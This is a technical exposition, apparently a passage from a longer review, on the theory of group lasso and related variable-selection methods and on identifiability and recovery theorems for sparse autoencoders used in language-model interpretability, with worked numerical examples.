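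This fix depends on the first estimate. Wei and Huang require that estimate to be small on every inactive group and to stay above a fixed fraction of the smallest true effect on every active one. They call this their most critical condition and say that it is generally difficult to establish. Least squares meets it when there are few variables. When there are more groups than samples, Wei and Huang use the group lasso itself as the first estimate, which works under further assumptions about correlation and the number of active groups. Any group that this first run sets to zero gets an infinite weight in the second, so the second run can remove wrongly included groups but cannot restore wrongly omitted ones.

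The theorems also hold the true coefficients fixed while the sample grows, so every real effect eventually becomes much larger than the noise. *On the Distribution of the Adaptive LASSO Estimator* cautions that such results can mislead about how an estimator behaves, especially one that selects variables. Suppose $X_2$ in the example had a coefficient of 0.2 instead of 1. With 100 observations, its first estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.15 and could easily be near zero, in which case the adaptive weight would help to remove a true variable.

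Strong correlations also make the first estimate noisier. For that case, Zou suggests ridge regression, which stabilises the coefficients with a squared penalty whose strength must also be tuned. Bach warns that in his extension to groups of functions, the first estimate may overfit with too little of this regularisation, while too much makes all the weights equal. The second step is then the ordinary group lasso, subject to the same correlation condition.

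## What grouping gains, and what happens when the groups are wrong

In the three-variable example, grouping helped only because it lowered the penalty on the true pair. Grouping helps more dependably when there are many more candidate variables than observations. If the true features come in known groups, far fewer supports are possible, so an analyst needs less data to rule out the wrong ones.

### How grouping saves data

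Huang and Zhang (2009), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, describe a set of true coefficients by two numbers: the number $g$ of groups needed to cover all the nonzero ones, and the total number $k$ of variables in those groups. Let there be $p$ variables in $m$ groups of equal size, with $s$ nonzero coefficients. For random Gaussian data, the sample size that guarantees accurate coefficients grows like

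$$\text{group lasso: } k+g\ln\frac{m}{g},\qquad\qquad \text{lasso: } s\ln\frac{p}{s}$$

The logarithmic term in the required number of observations comes from locating nonzero coefficients or groups among many candidates. The lasso needs that many observations for every nonzero coefficient, while the group lasso needs them once per group, plus roughly one observation for each coefficient in the group. Noise scales similarly. Its projection onto a group of $k_0$ variables has length about $\sigma\sqrt{k_0}$, and the extra margin that guards against an unusually large value does not grow with the size of the group.

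Suppose 100,000 variables form 5,000 groups of 20, and every variable in five of the groups matters. The formulas give 135 for the group lasso and 691 for the lasso. They leave out constants, so only the ratio is meaningful, and here the group lasso needs about a fifth of the data. When every member of the active groups matters, this ratio equals $1/\ln(m/g)+1/k_0$, so grouping reduces the data needed by a factor that is always smaller than both the group size and the logarithm. With 512 variables in groups of four and 16 groups active, the ratio is 0.73. Huang and Zhang simulated that case with 192 observations and little noise. In the run they display, the relative error of the coefficients was 0.34 for the lasso and 0.04 for the group lasso.

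Both formulas give sample sizes that are sufficient in theory, and the one for the lasso might simply be pessimistic. Lounici, Pontil and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle Inequalities and Optimal Inference under Group Sparsity*, therefore proved a lower bound on the lasso's error, which *A Selective Review of Group Selection in High-Dimensional Models* (2012) presents as the demonstration that the group lasso can do better. They consider $T$ regressions with $n$ observations each and the same $M$ candidate variables, of which the same $s$ matter in every regression. Each group holds one variable's $T$ coefficients. If the variables are uncorrelated and the true effects are large enough, the mean squared prediction errors satisfy

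$$\text{lasso}\ \ge\ c_1\,\sigma^2\,\frac{s\log(MT)}{n},\qquad\qquad \text{group lasso}\ \le\ c_2\,\sigma^2\,\frac{s}{n}\left(1+\frac{A\log M}{T}\right)$$

Once $T$ is well above $\log M$, the number of candidate variables hardly affects the group lasso. The theorems prove that the errors grow differently, but they don't predict the gain in an ordinary data set. At the smallest penalty they cover, $c_1$ is about 2 and $c_2$ is 128, so the two bounds separate only when $\log(MT)$ exceeds 64.

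To select the right groups, Lounici and colleagues also drop every group whose estimated norm is below a threshold. Their proof that this works requires the correlations between variables in each regression to stay below $1/(14s)$. With 12 relevant variables, the limit is 0.006, stricter than the 0.04 in Zhao and Yu's worst-case bound for the lasso.

### Several outcomes with one support

Obozinski, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Support union recovery in high-dimensional multivariate regression*, studied selection directly. They regress $K$ outcomes on the same $p$ variables and look for the $s$ variables that matter to at least one outcome. For independent Gaussian variables, the group lasso switches from failure to success at a sample size near

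$$n=2\,\psi\,\log(p-s),\qquad \frac{s}{K}\le\psi\le s$$

With one outcome, $\psi=s$, and the formula agrees with the leading term of Wainwright's threshold for the lasso. For the hospital with 500 measurements, 12 of which matter, the formula gives a threshold of 149 patients. If the hospital records four outcomes that depend on the same 12 measurements, $\psi$ can fall to 3 and the threshold to 37 patients.

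The saving depends on how the coefficients of the four outcomes are related. It is fourfold if the four coefficient patterns are orthogonal and of equal size, but there is none if they are identical. Orthogonal patterns spread the chance correlations that let irrelevant variables into the model over four directions, so they are small in each. If the patterns are identical, these correlations all add up in one direction, and the fourth outcome adds no information beyond the first.

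When the relevant variables are uncorrelated, this form of the group lasso never needs more data than separate lassos. It sometimes needs more when variables are correlated, although Obozinski and colleagues call their examples of this "arguably not generic".

### When the groups do not fit

A different penalty for shared supports can do much worse. Negahban and Wainwright (2009), in *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions*, analysed a penalty that sums each variable's *largest* absolute coefficient across regressions, instead of its Euclidean norm. Once a variable has a nonzero coefficient in one regression, its coefficients in the others can grow to the same size without increasing the penalty. That helps if the variable matters in every regression, but if it matters in only one, the penalty does nothing to keep its other coefficients at zero.

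For two regressions with independent Gaussian variables and $s$ relevant variables each, of which a fraction $\alpha$ is shared, the threshold is $n=(4-3\alpha)\,s\log(p-(2-\alpha)s)$. Separate lassos need $2s\log(p-s)$. With 500 variables and 12 relevant ones in each regression, the formulas give these sample sizes:

| Relevant variables shared | Largest-coefficient penalty | Separate lassos |
|---|---|---|
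| 12 of 12 | 74 | 149 |
| 8 of 12 | 148 | 149 |
| 6 of 12 | 185 | 149 |
| 0 of 12 | 296 | 149 |

The joint method helps only if the regressions share more than two thirds of their relevant variables. Simulations with up to 512 variables closely matched the predicted thresholds. These numbers do not apply to the group lasso, but they show that the same mismatch can affect two penalties with the same purpose very differently.

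The group lasso performs worse when groups mix relevant and irrelevant variables. Huang and Zhang repeated their simulation with 64 relevant variables out of 512, but spread them over 16 groups of 16, so on average only a quarter of the variables in each active group were relevant. The lasso's error barely changed, at 0.36, while the group lasso's rose to 0.67. The sample-size formulas predict this reversal. The group lasso's requirement rises from 97 to 267, because $k$ counts all 256 members of the active groups, while the lasso's stays at 133.

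Even perfect group selection would have been misleading here, because selecting a group selects all its members, and 192 of the 256 selected variables had no effect. According to Huang and Zhang, variations of the group lasso do not easily fix this. The penalty has to be strong enough to dominate the noise in a whole group, and a penalty that strong causes a bias that grows with $k$. In the example with groups of 20, the lasso does better by the formulas once fewer than about three members of each active group have an effect.

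The sizes of the active groups matter too. Huang and Zhang mixed 32 large groups with 32 single-variable groups and made four groups active. The group lasso did better than the lasso when all four were large and worse when all four were single variables, even though it used the usual penalty weights, the square roots of the group sizes.

### Too many groups in the model

The group lasso still tends to select too many groups when there are more groups than observations, but Wei and Huang proved a limit on the excess. If the penalty is strong enough and no small collection of groups is nearly redundant, then with probability tending to 1 the number of selected groups is at most $2+4d\bar c$ times the true number. Here $d$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest group size, and $\bar c\ge1$ measures how far the variables in such small collections are from being uncorrelated with equal variances.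 Even in the ideal case, where $d$ and $\bar c$ both equal 1, the bound is six times the true number of groups.

In their simulations with 200 observations and 210 groups, the number of extra groups selected ranged from almost none to many. With four true groups and equal group sizes, the group lasso selected 4.0 groups on average and exactly the right ones in 86.5% of runs. With eight true groups and two group sizes, it selected 12.9 on average, with a median of 9, and exactly the right ones in 7% of runs. With the same eight effects but only ten candidate groups, it selected 8.9 on average and exactly the right ones in 40% of runs, so the number of candidates explains part of the difference. The rest can't be traced to a single cause, because the number of true groups, their sizes and their effects all changed between the two larger simulations. An adaptive second step raised exact selection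 from 7% to 47% in the larger simulation with eight true groups. It could not have exceeded 66.5%, the share of runs in which the first step kept every true group.

*False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2017) proves that the lasso selects irrelevant variables even when the variables are independent and the true effects are very large. The result assumes that the numbers of observations, variables and true effects grow in proportion, so that a fixed fraction of the variables matters. As the penalty weakens, irrelevant variables enter the model among the true ones, long before the last true one enters. Stronger effects do not help beyond a certain point, because the part of the signal that shrinkage leaves unexplained grows with them.

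The result is consistent with Wainwright's threshold, which requires about 2,900 observations for 1,000 variables and 200 true effects. An analyst with only 1,000 observations should expect any lasso model that finds most of the true variables to include some false ones, however clean the data.

### Overlapping groups

So far each variable has belonged to one group, but groups can overlap. A gene, for example, can take part in several biological pathways. With overlapping groups, the ordinary group penalty drops a variable as soon as *any* of its groups is set to zero, so the possible supports are the sets of variables that remain after removing a union of groups. With the groups $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, setting the first to zero leaves only variable 3, which is not a group by itself.

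Obozinski, Jacob and Vert (2011), in *Group Lasso with Overlaps*, wanted the support itself to be a union of groups. Their latent group lasso writes $w$ as a sum of vectors $v^g$, each of which is zero outside its group $g$, and penalises these pieces:

$$\Omega(w)=\min\Big\{\sum_g d_g\|v^g\|\ :\ \sum_g v^g=w\Big\}$$

Variable 2 now stays in the model if either of its groups is active. One can compute the estimate by copying each shared column once for every group that contains it and running the ordinary group lasso on the copies.

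The copies are identical columns, so the data cannot determine how to divide a coefficient among them. Suppose four variables have coefficient 1 each, and the groups are $\{1,2\}$, $\{3,4\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$, all with weight 1. The first two groups produce these coefficients at a penalty of $2\sqrt2$, and so do the last two groups and any weighted average of the two solutions. Even someone who knew the coefficients exactly could not tell which groups generated them. The decomposition is never unique in this arrangement when all four coefficients are nonzero.

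A unique decomposition can also be wrong. With three variables, coefficients $(1,1,1)$ and the groups $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, the decomposition with the smallest penalty, 2.12, uses all three groups. The smallest penalty with two groups is 2.24. If only two groups generated the data, the third is an artifact of the penalty.

For this reason, Obozinski, Jacob and Vert define the target of recovery through the penalty itself. The strong group-support contains every group that appears in at least one cheapest decomposition of the true $w$. The weak group-support also includes groups that lie exactly at the limit for entering. Let $J_1$ be the set of variables covered by the weak group-support. The vector $\alpha$ has the role that $u$ had in Bach's condition, with $\alpha_g=d_gv^g/\|v^g\|$ for each group in use. The conditions apply to every group $g$ outside the weak group-support:

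$$\text{(C1)}\quad \left\|\Sigma_{gJ_1}\Sigma_{J_1J_1}^{-1}\alpha_{J_1}\right\|\le d_g,\qquad\qquad \text{(C2)}\quad \left\|\Sigma_{gJ_1}\Sigma_{J_1J_1}^{-1}\alpha_{J_1}\right\|<d_g$$

When the number of variables is fixed and $\lambda_n$ shrinks as in Bach's theorem, (C1) is necessary and (C2) is sufficient for the method to select only groups from the weak group-support, with probability tending to 1. The method also selects all the right groups if the nonzero coefficients are exactly those in $J_1$ and the strong and weak group-supports coincide.

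Overlap between groups makes these conditions harder to meet because it acts like correlation. Suppose all variables are uncorrelated, an active group has ten members with equal coefficients, and an inactive group shares nine of them. With weights of 1, the left-hand side for the inactive group is $\sqrt{0.9}\approx 0.95$, close to the limit, whereas with disjoint groups it would be zero. Excluding such a group may take a lot of data. Changing the weights does not always help, since for some collections of groups no fixed weights make every union of groups recoverable.

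### Variables too similar to tell apart

Real variables can be nearly as alike as those copies. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ have variance 1 and correlation 0.99, and let $y$ be $X_1$ plus noise with standard deviation 1. With 100 observations, least squares estimates the sum of the two coefficients with a standard error of 0.10 and their difference with a standard error of 1.41. We can therefore be sure that the pair matters, but we have little evidence about which variable does.

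No selection method can overcome this. Even if an analyst already knows that exactly one of the two variables has an effect and that its coefficient is 1, the best possible rule is to choose the variable that fits better, and that rule is wrong in 24% of samples of 100 observations. The error rate depends on $n(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so it drops to about 1% with 1,000 observations. At $\rho=1$ it stays at 50% for any sample size, and only the cluster is identifiable unless someone can change one variable while holding the other fixed.

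As Gauraha and Parui note, the lasso tends to select one or a few members of a highly correlated set. The choice can look decisive even where the data hardly support it. The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie introduced in 2005, instead tends to keep such variables together by adding a squared penalty:

$$\min_w\ \frac1{2n}\|y-Xw\|_2^2+\lambda_1\|w\|_1+\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

If it selects two standardised variables with the same sign, subtracting their optimality conditions bounds the gap between their coefficients:

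$$|\hat w_i-\hat w_j|\le\frac{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\lambda_2}\cdot\frac{\|y\|_2}{\sqrt n}$$

As the correlation approaches 1, the coefficients must become equal, which Zou and Hastie called the grouping effect. It avoids an arbitrary choice, but the squared penalty causes the equality, so equal coefficients are not evidence that both variables matter. With $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=0.1$ and unlimited data from the example, the elastic net's coefficients are 0.47 and 0.38, although the second variable has no effect. The lasso with $\lambda=0.1$ would correctly select only the first variable, with coefficients of 0.9 and 0. Neither result shows how weak the evidence was in a sample of 100. Gauraha and Parui note that the elastic net does not use the correlation pattern explicitly and does not report which variables form a group.

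The analyst can make the groups explicit by clustering the variables by their correlations, without using $y$, before selection. The cluster representative lasso replaces each cluster with its average, while the cluster group lasso keeps all the variables and treats each cluster as a group. Averaging works well if the effects within a cluster have the same sign. If they nearly cancel, the average carries almost no signal, and Gauraha and Parui recommend the group lasso.

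Clustering is slow and unreliable when there are very many variables and most are noise. To reduce this problem, Gauraha and Parui first run the lasso, add every variable that correlates strongly with a selected one, and cluster only this smaller set. The added variables protect against the lasso's arbitrary choice within a cluster. Their proof that the procedure finds the right groups assumes that the clustering is correct, that the group version of the irrepresentable condition holds, and that active groups contain, in effect, no irrelevant variables that need separating from the relevant ones. The proof therefore doesn't show that the procedure can identify which member of a mixed cluster produced the effect.

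### Limiting false selections

Exact recovery is often out of reach, and some methods instead bound how many false variables they select. Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann published in 2010, runs the lasso or another selector on many random halves of the data. It keeps the variables that appear in at least a fraction $\pi$ of the runs, where $\pi$ is above one half. If each run selects $q$ of the $p$ variables on average, the expected number $V$ of false selections satisfies

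$$E[V]\le\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}$$

For the hospital's 500 measurements, with 20 selected per run and $\pi=0.9$, the bound is one false variable. The proof assumes that every irrelevant variable is equally likely to be selected and that the selector does no worse than random guessing. The first assumption rarely holds when some irrelevant variables correlate with true ones. Those variables can be selected in run after run, because a bias from the penalty recurs in every half of the data. Shah and Samworth later removed both assumptions, but their bound covers selections of variables that the base method rarely selects, which are not necessarily the irrelevant ones.

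Near-duplicates cause the opposite error. In the example with correlation 0.99, a selector that keeps the better-fitting member of the pair would choose $X_1$ in about 69% of random halves of the data and $X_2$ in about 31%. Neither reaches 90%, so stability selection would miss an effect that is present in every run. Counting how often *either* variable appears solves the problem. Repeated training of neural networks raises the same issue, since a subspace can recur even when no single latent does.

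Knockoffs, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015, control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selections that are false. For each variable, the analyst constructs an artificial copy without looking at $y$. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals, and each has the same correlation with every *other* original variable as its own original does. The analyst then fits a model to originals and copies together and scores each original by how far it outperforms its copy. An irrelevant variable is as likely to lose to its copy as to win, so large losses give an estimate of the number of false wins. With a target of 10%, the analyst lowers the score threshold $t$ as far as possible while

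$$\frac{1+\#\{\text{scores}\le -t\}}{\#\{\text{scores}\ge t\}}\le 0.1$$

This guarantee holds at any sample size and needs no irrepresentable condition, but the original construction needs a linear model with Gaussian noise and, in its standard form, at least twice as many observations as variables. The hospital, with 200 patients and 500 measurements, would have to use a later version that allows any relation between $y$ and the variables but requires knowing the joint distribution of the variables.

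Strong correlation leaves the guarantee intact but makes discoveries rare. In the pair with correlation 0.99, the copy of $X_1$ must also have correlation 0.99 with $X_2$, which forces its correlation with $X_1$ to be at least 0.96, so a variable with a real effect can hardly outperform its copy. Dai and Barber's group knockoffs (2016) copy each group as a whole. The two copies must still have correlation 0.99 with each other, but they can be nearly uncorrelated with the original pair, so a real effect stands out again. The error rate then applies to groups, and a group counts as a true discovery if at least one member has an effect. With Huang and Zhang's mixed groups, a list with no false groups could still consist mostly of irrelevant variables.

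## Theorems about dictionaries that must themselves be learned

The results so far apply when the variables are known and the task is to choose among them. An SAE must also learn its directions, using the same activations that those directions will explain. Most theorems about this problem assume that the activations are sparse sums of true directions. They concern whether training finds those directions or others that serve the objective equally well.

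### What the data leave undetermined

Suppose every activation vector is $x=Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the true directions and $z$ is a sparse code. For any invertible matrix $M$, the dictionary $DM$ with the codes $M^{-1}z$ produces the same activations, as Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, because $M^{-1}z$ usually has many more nonzero entries than $z$, but the order and scale of the columns remain arbitrary. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, therefore count a feature as recovered when some latent points in nearly the same direction, whatever the latent's scale or position in the dictionary.

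Features that always occur together are harder to recover. If two features are always active in the same proportion, only their sum ever appears in the data, and no method can separate them. If the proportion varies but neither feature ever occurs alone, the activations fill a wedge between the two directions. Any other pair of directions whose wedge contains the data gives codes that are just as sparse. An L1 penalty favors the narrowest such wedge, because the coefficients are smallest there. The edges of that wedge are the true directions only if each feature sometimes occurs almost alone. Recovery theorems therefore assume that features sometimes occur apart. For example, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) requires that two random inputs sometimes share exactly one latent.

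The arbitrary order of the columns also explains why the objective is not jointly convex. Halfway between the best solution and a copy with two columns swapped, those two columns are equal, so the dictionary has one fewer distinct direction and generally fits worse. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

### When a dictionary allows only one sparse code

Even when the dictionary is known, an activation can have more than one code. For example, if a dictionary in the plane contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.71,\,0.71)$, the activation $(1,1)$ is both the sum of the first two and 1.41 times the third. Three classical properties of a dictionary rule out this ambiguity.

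The *spark* is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, which is three in this example. If two different codes with at most $k$ nonzero entries gave the same activation, their difference would combine at most $2k$ columns into zero. A spark above $2k$ makes that impossible. But it rules out only exact matches, so with a tiny error in the activation, two very different codes could still fit almost equally well. The spark is also intractable to compute for large dictionaries.

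The *coherence* $\mu$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different unit columns, and a computer can find it by checking every pair. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that if

$$k<\tfrac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\right)$$

then a code with $k$ nonzero entries is the only one that sparse for its activation, and minimising the L1 norm finds it. The same inequality guarantees the irrepresentable condition for every choice of $k$ columns. It is Zhao and Yu's limit of $1/(2q-1)$ on the correlations, solved for the number of active variables.

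The *restricted isometry property* requires any small set of columns to be nearly orthogonal. For every $z$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries, it demands

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|_2^2\le\|Dz\|_2^2\le(1+\delta)\|z\|_2^2$$

with a small $\delta$. Two different codes then give clearly different activations, so small errors in the activation cause only small errors in the code. Random directions have this property with high probability if there are enough dimensions, but verifying it for a particular dictionary means checking an astronomical number of subsets.

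### How many active features the guarantees cover

Consider 24,576 unit directions in 768 dimensions, a size that researchers use for small language models such as GPT-2 small. So many directions can't all be perpendicular. The Welch bound gives the lowest coherence that $N$ directions in $d$ dimensions could have:

$$\mu\ge\sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d(N-1)}}=\sqrt{\frac{23{,}808}{768\times 24{,}575}}\approx 0.0355$$

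The coherence guarantee covers at most 14 active features, since $\frac12(1+1/0.0355)$ is 14.6, but SAEs of this size often run at an L0 near 120. Reaching even 14 requires directions spread out as evenly as the bound allows. Among 24,576 random directions, the largest of the 302 million pairwise inner products is about 0.21, so the guarantee covers only 2 active features.

This gap does not prove that recovery fails at 120. The guarantee is sufficient, not necessary, because it allows for a worst case in which all the inner products are as large as the maximum and their effects add up. Other results give higher limits for the same dictionary size:

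| Result | What it promises | Active features covered |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, most even directions conceivable | L1 minimisation finds every code | 14 |
| Coherence, random directions | L1 minimisation finds every code | 2 |
| Wainwright's lasso threshold, random directions | The right support for a typical code, despite noise | about 36 |
| Rule of thumb for restricted isometry, random directions | Codes that are stable under small errors | about 64 |
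| Spark, random directions | At most one code, without any error | 384 |

The limit of 64 comes from the rule $d\ge 2k\ln(N/k)$, in which Barin Pacela and colleagues use 2 as a typical constant. They conclude that enlarging a dictionary is "essentially free", and for their example of 4,096 dimensions and 50 active features, the rule permits an enormous number of directions. But with 120 active features and 24,576 directions, it requires about 1,280 dimensions, and GPT-2 small has 768. Only the spark result still applies there, and it guarantees that the right code is unique when there is no error but gives no practical way to find it.

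### Does overcompleteness break the irrepresentable condition?

The coherence bound shows that a dictionary can have many more columns than dimensions and still meet the irrepresentable condition for every small enough set of active features. With one active feature, the condition requires only that no other column be parallel to the active one. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) write in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that the condition "is necessarily violated" in overcomplete language-model dictionaries, but this is not true in general.

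At an L0 of 120, the claim is much more plausible. For 120 random directions with positive coefficients, the value $v_i$ of an inactive latent varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.43. Roughly 1% of the inactive latents (about 250) would then exceed the limit of 1. So the condition fails because too many features are active relative to the number of dimensions, not because of overcompleteness alone.

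Trained dictionaries can also be far more coherent than random ones. The TopK SAEs that Chaudhry and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents, had a maximum coherence of 1.000 at L0 values from 32 to 128. These SAEs contained near-duplicate latents, and data can hardly determine which latent in such a pair should be active. The near-duplicate latents do not show that the network's own features are nearly parallel, since training can produce duplicates of a single direction.

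The paper's main concern is dead latents, which never activate. When columns are nearly parallel, a small change in the activation can switch the L1 solution from one latent to another. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that an encoder with one linear layer can't follow such jumps, so training silences some of the latents. Their proposed remedy, the adaptive elastic net, combines two penalties known from regression:

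$$\frac12\|x-Dh\|_2^2+\lambda_1\sum_i w_i|h_i|+\lambda_2\|h\|_2^2$$

The squared penalty makes the best code change smoothly with the activation. For any fixed dictionary and weights, the code moves at most $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$ times as far as the activation. At $\lambda_2=10^{-4}$, the value used on Llama, that factor is about 35, so the bound is loose.

The weights $w_i$ adapt Zou's idea to a stream of text. Fitting twice would be too slow, so the method keeps a running average of each latent's activation over the training data. A latent's weight is the square root of the ratio of a reference activity to this average, limited to between 0.01 and 10. A latent with a quarter of the reference activity gets a weight of 2, and one with a hundredth or less gets the maximum of 10. Because the average combines how strongly a latent activates with how often, a strong but very rare feature can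 receive the same penalty as noise.

According to their third theorem, the method identifies all the true latents (those that are ever active) in a fixed dictionary, regardless of coherence. The theorem assumes that every true latent has an average activity above some minimum, that the running averages converge to the correct values, and that the penalty vanishes on true latents while growing without limit on spurious ones. The correct average for a spurious latent is zero, so the assumption about running averages already separates the true latents from the spurious ones. Wei and Huang called this requirement on the first estimate their most critical condition for the adaptive group lasso. The theorem also doesn't determine which few true latents should be active on a particular input once the L1 penalty on them has vanished.

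On Llama at an L0 near 128, the adaptive elastic net left 39% of latents dead and explained 47% of the variance, while TopK left 80% dead and explained 66%. The comparison disadvantages TopK because the experimenters left out the auxiliary loss that usually keeps its latents alive. They attribute the elastic net's more even use of latents to heavier penalties on the most active ones, but their formula gives those latents the lightest penalties. Counting dead latents also doesn't measure whether the live ones point in true directions.

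### Errors that the objective permits or rewards

Many wrong dictionaries can reconstruct the data well. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) proves that when features are independent, nonnegative and extremely sparse, the reconstruction loss shared by SAEs and crosscoders is approximately a sum of separate errors, one for each feature. This approximate loss is zero exactly when the model reconstructs each true direction presented alone. When there are more latents than features, some solutions bring it to zero without containing any true feature.

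An SAE can reconstruct its inputs perfectly even if none of its latents is a true feature. For example, let the true features be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and give an SAE three latents with directions $(0.71,\,0.71)$, $(0.71,\,-0.71)$ and $(-0.71,\,0.71)$. Each latent's activation is its inner product with the input, or zero if that is negative. The feature $(1,0)$ activates two latents at 0.71 each, and their directions, weighted by these activations, sum to $(1,0)$. The SAE reconstructs $(0,1)$ in the same way, and it also reconstructs every nonnegative mixture of the two features. An L1 penalty would distinguish this solution from the true features when they occur singly, because the activations for each feature sum to 1.41 instead of 1.

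When features form a hierarchy, though, the L1 penalty is lower for a wrong dictionary than for the true one. Suppose a network represents "dog" and "labrador" by perpendicular unit directions, and both are active at strength 1 on every labrador. With one latent for each direction, the L1 penalty on a labrador is $1+1=2$. If the labrador latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can represent the input by itself, with a penalty of 1.41. Reconstruction is just as good and the number of latents is the same, but the dog latent no longer activates on labradors. Here the penalty causes this error, which is called absorption.

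Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proves that the problem is general. He analyses dictionary learning with an L1 penalty and nonnegative codes, computed without any encoder, and makes no assumption about how the data arose. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the directions of latents $d$ and $e$, and let $m_e$ be the average activation of $e$. For a pair of latents, his condition for an optimum can be written as

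$$\min_{z_d=0}\frac{z_e}{m_e}\ \le\ 1-\cos\theta\ \le\ \max_{z_d=0}\frac{z_e}{m_e}$$

where the minimum and maximum run over the inputs on which $d$ is silent. If $d$ is "dog" and $e$ is "labrador", then $e$ is zero on all those inputs. Both limits are zero, and the condition holds only if the two directions coincide. No optimal dictionary can therefore contain a general feature and a more specific one that occurs only with it. Independent sparse features usually pass, because each varies over its full range while the other is off. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a pair that passes may still be wrong.

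The two common solutions, splitting and absorption, both make the latents mutually exclusive. Splitting replaces the general dog latent with one latent for each kind of dog, while absorption keeps the general latent only for dogs that have no latent of their own. Finding only specific latents in an SAE is therefore not evidence that the network lacks the general concept. Dorrell shows that if the dictionary has no labrador latent, the dog latent must tilt toward the labrador direction, even if the dog and labrador directions are perpendicular. This resembles the hedging that appears in simulations with too few latents.

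His analysis explains two more patterns as products of the objective. When codes must be nonnegative, a single variable gets two latents pointing in opposite directions if it is away from its lowest value more than half the time, and one latent if it is sparser. Sun and colleagues had found such opposite pairs in SAEs for the language model Gemma 2, and the pairs disappeared when the SAE allowed negative activations. The second pattern is splitting, which the objective favors as long as two latents with different directions share an input, because a new latent aimed straight at that input would lower the L1 penalty. In the limit of a very wide dictionary, there is an optimum with one latent for each distinct direction in the data, measured from the learned offset $b$.

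Dorrell tested his condition on an L1 SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Among about 14 million pairs of sufficiently active latents, he found no violations on web text like the SAE's training data. He did find violations when he applied the SAE to code, French or German text, or other layers. So the SAE had the properties that its objective imposes, and the test can help detect when a dictionary no longer fits its data. But latents that pass are not necessarily true features, because absorption can also produce latents that pass.

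*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026) also traces several failures to the objective, in a model where features are rays with positive strengths and data are unlimited. Merging and splitting follow directly from the objective. Absorption and differences between random seeds arise because directions are selected in sequence, and each one changes what remains for the next to explain. The paper also finds that recovering a feature's direction does not in general imply recovering its activation pattern, or vice versa. For example, the dog latent after absorption has the right direction but the wrong activation pattern. The two agree under special structure, such as when single features dominate the inputs that drive selection.

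### What the recovery theorems assume

The simplest way to exclude these failures is to assume that features rarely occur together. *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for an SAE without offsets or a penalty, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. The $n$ true features are independent and nonnegative, and each is zero with probability $S$. As $S$ tends to 1, the true directions minimise the reconstruction loss if the SAE has at least $n$ latents, and they are the only minimum if it has exactly $n$.

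"Extremely sparse" is a strong condition. For 95% of the nonempty inputs to contain a single feature, the average input must contain only about 0.1 features, leaving about 90% of inputs empty. With ReLU, recovering the correct code also requires that no two true directions have a positive inner product. At most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can satisfy this, or 1,536 in 768 dimensions. TopK with $K=1$ avoids this restriction but allows only one active feature per input.

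Cui and colleagues say their conditions are also necessary, based on counterexamples. The counterexample for sparsity has true directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The printed version uses the code $(1,1,0)$, which the SAE recovers correctly. The code $(1,1,1)$ does produce the failure they describe, because the two opposite features cancel in the activation. This proves that recovery can fail without extreme sparsity, but not that it always does.

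*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, the later version of this work by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, describes how recovery fails at lower sparsity, with some features shrinking until the wrong latent is the most active and others vanishing. To bring the loss closer to the error in the true features, their reweighted SAE multiplies the reconstruction error in each coordinate of the activation by a weight, near 1 for coordinates that respond to one concept and smaller for those that mix several. With $\Gamma$ as the diagonal matrix of weights, the remaining gap between the loss and that error would vanish if $D^\top\Gamma^2D$ were the identity matrix. When there are more features than dimensions, that matrix has too low a rank to be the identity, so reweighting can narrow the gap but cannot close it in general.

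Chen and colleagues allow several features to be present at once and prove that their training method, bias adaptation, finds them. Each latent has an offset that determines how often it activates. Bias adaptation lowers the offset of a latent that activates more often than a target frequency and raises the offset of one that almost never activates. In simulations, a latent learned a feature when its frequency was close to the feature's, and the theorem gives the range of frequencies for which this works.

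The theorem assumes random Gaussian feature directions, a constant number $s$ of active features per input, and little co-occurrence. Among the inputs where one feature is active, any other feature must be active on a fraction far below $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of features. For 24,576 features, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.6%. "Labrador" and "dog" violate this condition, because "dog" is active on 100% of the inputs with "labrador". The proof also assumes that the offsets stay fixed and that the latents' outputs are so small that each latent learns independently. Under these assumptions, every true feature has at least one latent whose direction converges to it within a constant number of steps.

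The theorem requires the number of latents to grow like $n\,p^{-s}$, where $p$ is the target frequency. For three active features, the permitted frequencies make this at least $n^3$, ignoring smaller factors, or about two million latents for 128 features. This requirement looks pessimistic, because in one of the paper's simulations, 8,192 latents with a range of target frequencies recovered all 128 features, even with up to 20 active at a time. When the targets didn't match the data, the method recovered only 3.9% of the features.

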